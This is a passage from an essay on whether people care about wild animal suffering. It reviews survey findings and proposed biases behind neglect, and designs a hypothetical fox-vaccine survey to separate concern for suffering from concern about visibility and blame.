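Support for the first question started highest, but fell by nearly 20% after people read the paragraph about intervention and by less than 10% after they read the others. Support for the two specific plans started low and rose by about 5% after the intervention paragraph and about 10% after the others.

Oddly, support for helping wild animals fell after people read arguments for helping them. People may have readily agreed to unspecified "steps" and then learned from the other two questions that the steps might include removing predators. Since everyone read some paragraph, we can't tell how far support would have fallen without one. But the larger fall after the word "intervention" suggests that many people object to interfering with nature. The study is a poor measure of whether people care, because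 a cautious person who cared about animals would not be happy with either of its specific plans.

In studies with 2,866 participants, Sleegers and Moss developed a better set of questions that separately measure caring about wild animals, support for intervening, the belief that wild animals live pleasant lives, and the belief that attempts to help don't work. In early tests, participants often thought of harm done by humans when the question was meant to be about natural harm. Older polls that didn't check for this may have measured opinions about human-caused harm, such as hunting and oil spills.

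Faunalytics' *Understanding People's Attitudes Towards Wild Animal Welfare* gives results for 830 people in the UK. About 90% agreed that they cared about wild animals in pain, whether the cause was human or natural. On a seven-point scale, caring averaged 5.38, while support for intervening averaged 4.32, just above neutral.

The researchers also asked about particular measures. Their sample was not representative of any country, but the differences are large:

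| | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Helping wild animals in fires and natural disasters | 96% | 1% |
| Vaccinating and healing sick wild animals | 83% | 7% |
| Supplying food, water and shelter | 79% | 10% |
| Research into altering nature to improve their lives | 54% | 27% |
| Controlling their fertility to manage numbers | 42% | 34% |
| Genetically modifying them to improve welfare | 14% | 70% |

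People will evidently say that an animal deserves help even when no one is to blame for its suffering. Nobody is to blame for an earthquake or for most diseases, yet support for helping the animals they harm is as high as support for better treatment of farm animals. Support varies much more with the method of helping than with whether anyone is to blame. Biologists, vets and students seem to have similar preferences, since Animal Ethics found in interviews that they were most interested in vaccination, help in extreme weather and help for animals in cities.

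But as in the polls on farm animals, participants didn't have to give anything up to answer this way. Some supporters of vaccination may also have been thinking of rabies, which people can catch. Participants could also keep a small sum of money or give it to a charity for malaria, farmed animals or wild animals, and those who said they cared more about wild animals were more likely to choose the wild-animal charity. So the caring scores were somewhat related to behavior, although this result doesn't show how much the typical participant would give up.

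### Biases that might explain neglect

The animal advocate Ben Davidow (2013) offers several reasons why so many people say they care about suffering in nature but so few do anything about it. We notice rare events, such as shark attacks, but this suffering is constant. The victims are mostly small creatures we have no dealings with. People also trust the status quo, and nature has always been part of it. They like to think the world is just, so they resist the idea that most creatures are born to suffer. Large numbers of victims don't move them. Finally, there is no perpetrator, which Davidow thinks is probably one of the most important reasons.

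Animal Ethics has a longer list of biases, which overlaps with his. According to the list, people judge life in the wild by its survivors, because documentaries tend to show healthy adult animals and the young that die within days leave no trace. People may also reason that if humans harm animals, nature must be good for them. They also tend to judge omissions more leniently than acts, and to respond to proportions more than to totals. Animal Ethics thinks many would rather help 90% of 1,000 animals than 0.1% of 10 million, although the first option helps only 900 animals and the second helps 10,000. Vinding (2020), in *Ten Biases Against Prioritizing Wild-Animal Suffering*, adds the power of emotional footage, and suspects that advocates underestimate how receptive the public would be.

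These guesses are plausible, but some have done badly in tests. Davidow relies partly on the finding that a single victim moves people more than statistics do, which later experiments mostly failed to reproduce. His emphasis on perpetrators also looks doubtful, at least for human victims. According to Pacific Standard's *Not All Suffering Prompts Equal Generosity*, the psychologist Hanna Zagefka and her colleagues found in four experiments that people give more after natural disasters than after disasters caused by humans, such as civil wars. Donors seem to think victims of natural disasters are less to blame for their plight and do more to help themselves. If blame affects giving in this way, people should be generous to wild animals too, since nobody blames a deer for starving.

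The British participants tended to think that wild animals live pleasant lives, with an average rating of 5.05 out of 7. Those who believed this more strongly cared slightly more about wild animals (a correlation of 0.19) and were slightly more willing to intervene (0.18). This also counts against the idea that people neglect wild animals because they picture nature as a paradise. Perhaps people who love nature are both fond of animals and optimistic about their lives. The belief could still slightly reduce each person's concern, since a correlation between people can't rule that out.

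The more people believed that nothing helps, the less they cared (−0.29) and the less they supported intervening (−0.35). Here too, people who don't care may find it comfortable to believe that nothing can be done.

### Reasons to leave wild animals alone

The word "bias" implies that people would want to help if they thought clearly. But someone could think clearly, want less suffering, and still have reasons to leave wild animals alone.

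The philosopher Oscar Horta argues in *Why the Situation of Animals in the Wild Should Concern Us* that most wild animals' lives are not good on the whole, because of the way they reproduce. A cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only two of a pair's offspring survive, on average, to replace their parents. If a pair produces two million eggs, the other 1,999,998 don't survive to adulthood. Horta thinks that most animals die so young that they experience little besides the pain of dying. But his conclusion depends on how many of the eggs hatch and how many of the young live long enough to feel anything. A person who doubts that a cod larva a few millimetres long can suffer may accept Horta's arithmetic and still think that the sea contains more good than bad.

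Fear of doing harm is another reason. One reader of Horta's article objected that if we stop ghost crabs from eating baby turtles, the crabs will starve. Even a vaccine could backfire, because a population saved from disease may grow until it runs out of food. Animal Ethics acknowledges this risk and suggests combining such help with contraception. Horta replies to such worries that we should learn how to help, and points out that people already vaccinate wild animals, feed them in national parks and rescue orphans. This is a good answer to anyone who says nothing can be done, but a weaker one to someone asked to support redesigning an ecosystem today, because nobody yet knows how to do that safely.

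Some people value wild places and wild processes for themselves, predators included, and evidence can't correct this respect for nature as it could a mistaken belief. In a survey described in Animal Charity Evaluators' *Does Animal Advocacy Messaging Influence Support for Policies Affecting Wild-animal Suffering?*, answers to questions about habitat destruction averaged close to "somewhat oppose", with many more people strongly opposed than strongly in favour. Fewer wild animals might mean less suffering, but respondents may not have thought of this, or may have considered it a very bad reason to cut down a forest. A conservationist who wants wolves back in a valley may care about deer but care more about keeping the valley wild. To learn how much she cares about the deer, we have to ask about helping them in ways that don't threaten the valley.

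### A vaccine for foxes

A survey can deal with these reasons by describing a case in which none of them applies. Suppose that a disease causes foxes several weeks of severe pain before it kills them, and that a county could put a vaccine in bait. The survey would tell respondents the following:

| Reason for not helping | What the survey stipulates |
|---|---|
| Doubt that the animals suffer | Vets have examined sick foxes and are sure that they are in severe pain |
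| Belief that wild lives are good | Healthy foxes live well, and this disease is the worst thing that happens to them |
| Doubt that anything can be done | The vaccine protected every fox in a large trial |
| Fear of doing harm | After ten years there were no ill effects on other species, and a contraceptive in the bait kept fox numbers steady |
| Respect for nature | The foxes live in the parks and gardens of a town |
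| Futility of paying alone | Every household will pay 10 dollars if most vote for the vaccine |

The survey should add that the disease can't spread to people or pets, and that foxes are in no danger of dying out. Otherwise some people will vote for the vaccine to protect their dogs or to save the species.

With these points fixed, the survey can vary the two things we are interested in. Half the respondents would read that people often come across sick foxes, and half that the foxes crawl into their dens and die out of sight. Within each half, some would read that the disease is natural and some that it escaped from the laboratory of a careless company, now bankrupt, which can't pay for the vaccine. Suppose the shares willing to pay 10 dollars were as follows:

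| | People see the foxes | The foxes die out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| The company is to blame | 72% | 61% |
| The disease is natural | 68% | 57% |

Hiding the foxes would reduce support by 11 percentage points, and removing the culprit would reduce it by 4. But 57% would still pay to prevent suffering that nobody sees and nobody caused, so most people in this sample would value preventing it at 10 dollars or more. If that figure were 15% and the others stayed the same, we could conclude that most people would pay only if there were a visible victim or someone to blame.

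Respondents may not believe what they read. Some of those in the study by Smith and colleagues may have doubted the imaginary pill, and people who distrust vaccines will distrust the one in this survey. The survey should end by asking respondents whether they believed each point, and the researchers should report the answers of those who did. A respondent might also pay just to stop thinking about the foxes she has read about. The question about the false report, in which she believes the sows are free but they are still in their crates, would help detect this motive. To see how much respect for nature matters, the researchers could ask again about foxes living in a wilderness instead of the town.

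If someone believes all of this and still votes no, relieving the foxes' pain is worth less than 10 dollars to her, and the survey should include lower prices. If she wouldn't pay even one dollar, but would pay 10 for foxes that people come across, her concern depends on the foxes being seen. If she would pay 10 only when the company is to blame, her concern is with the wrongdoing.

We can't draw conclusions this strong from the neglect of wild animals that we observe. Almost nobody has had the chance to buy such a vaccine, and people who do nothing for wild animals may doubt that small creatures feel pain, may expect any help to go wrong, or may never have thought about it. The same caution applies to the back patients, since the volunteers who offered them less help also believed they were in less pain.
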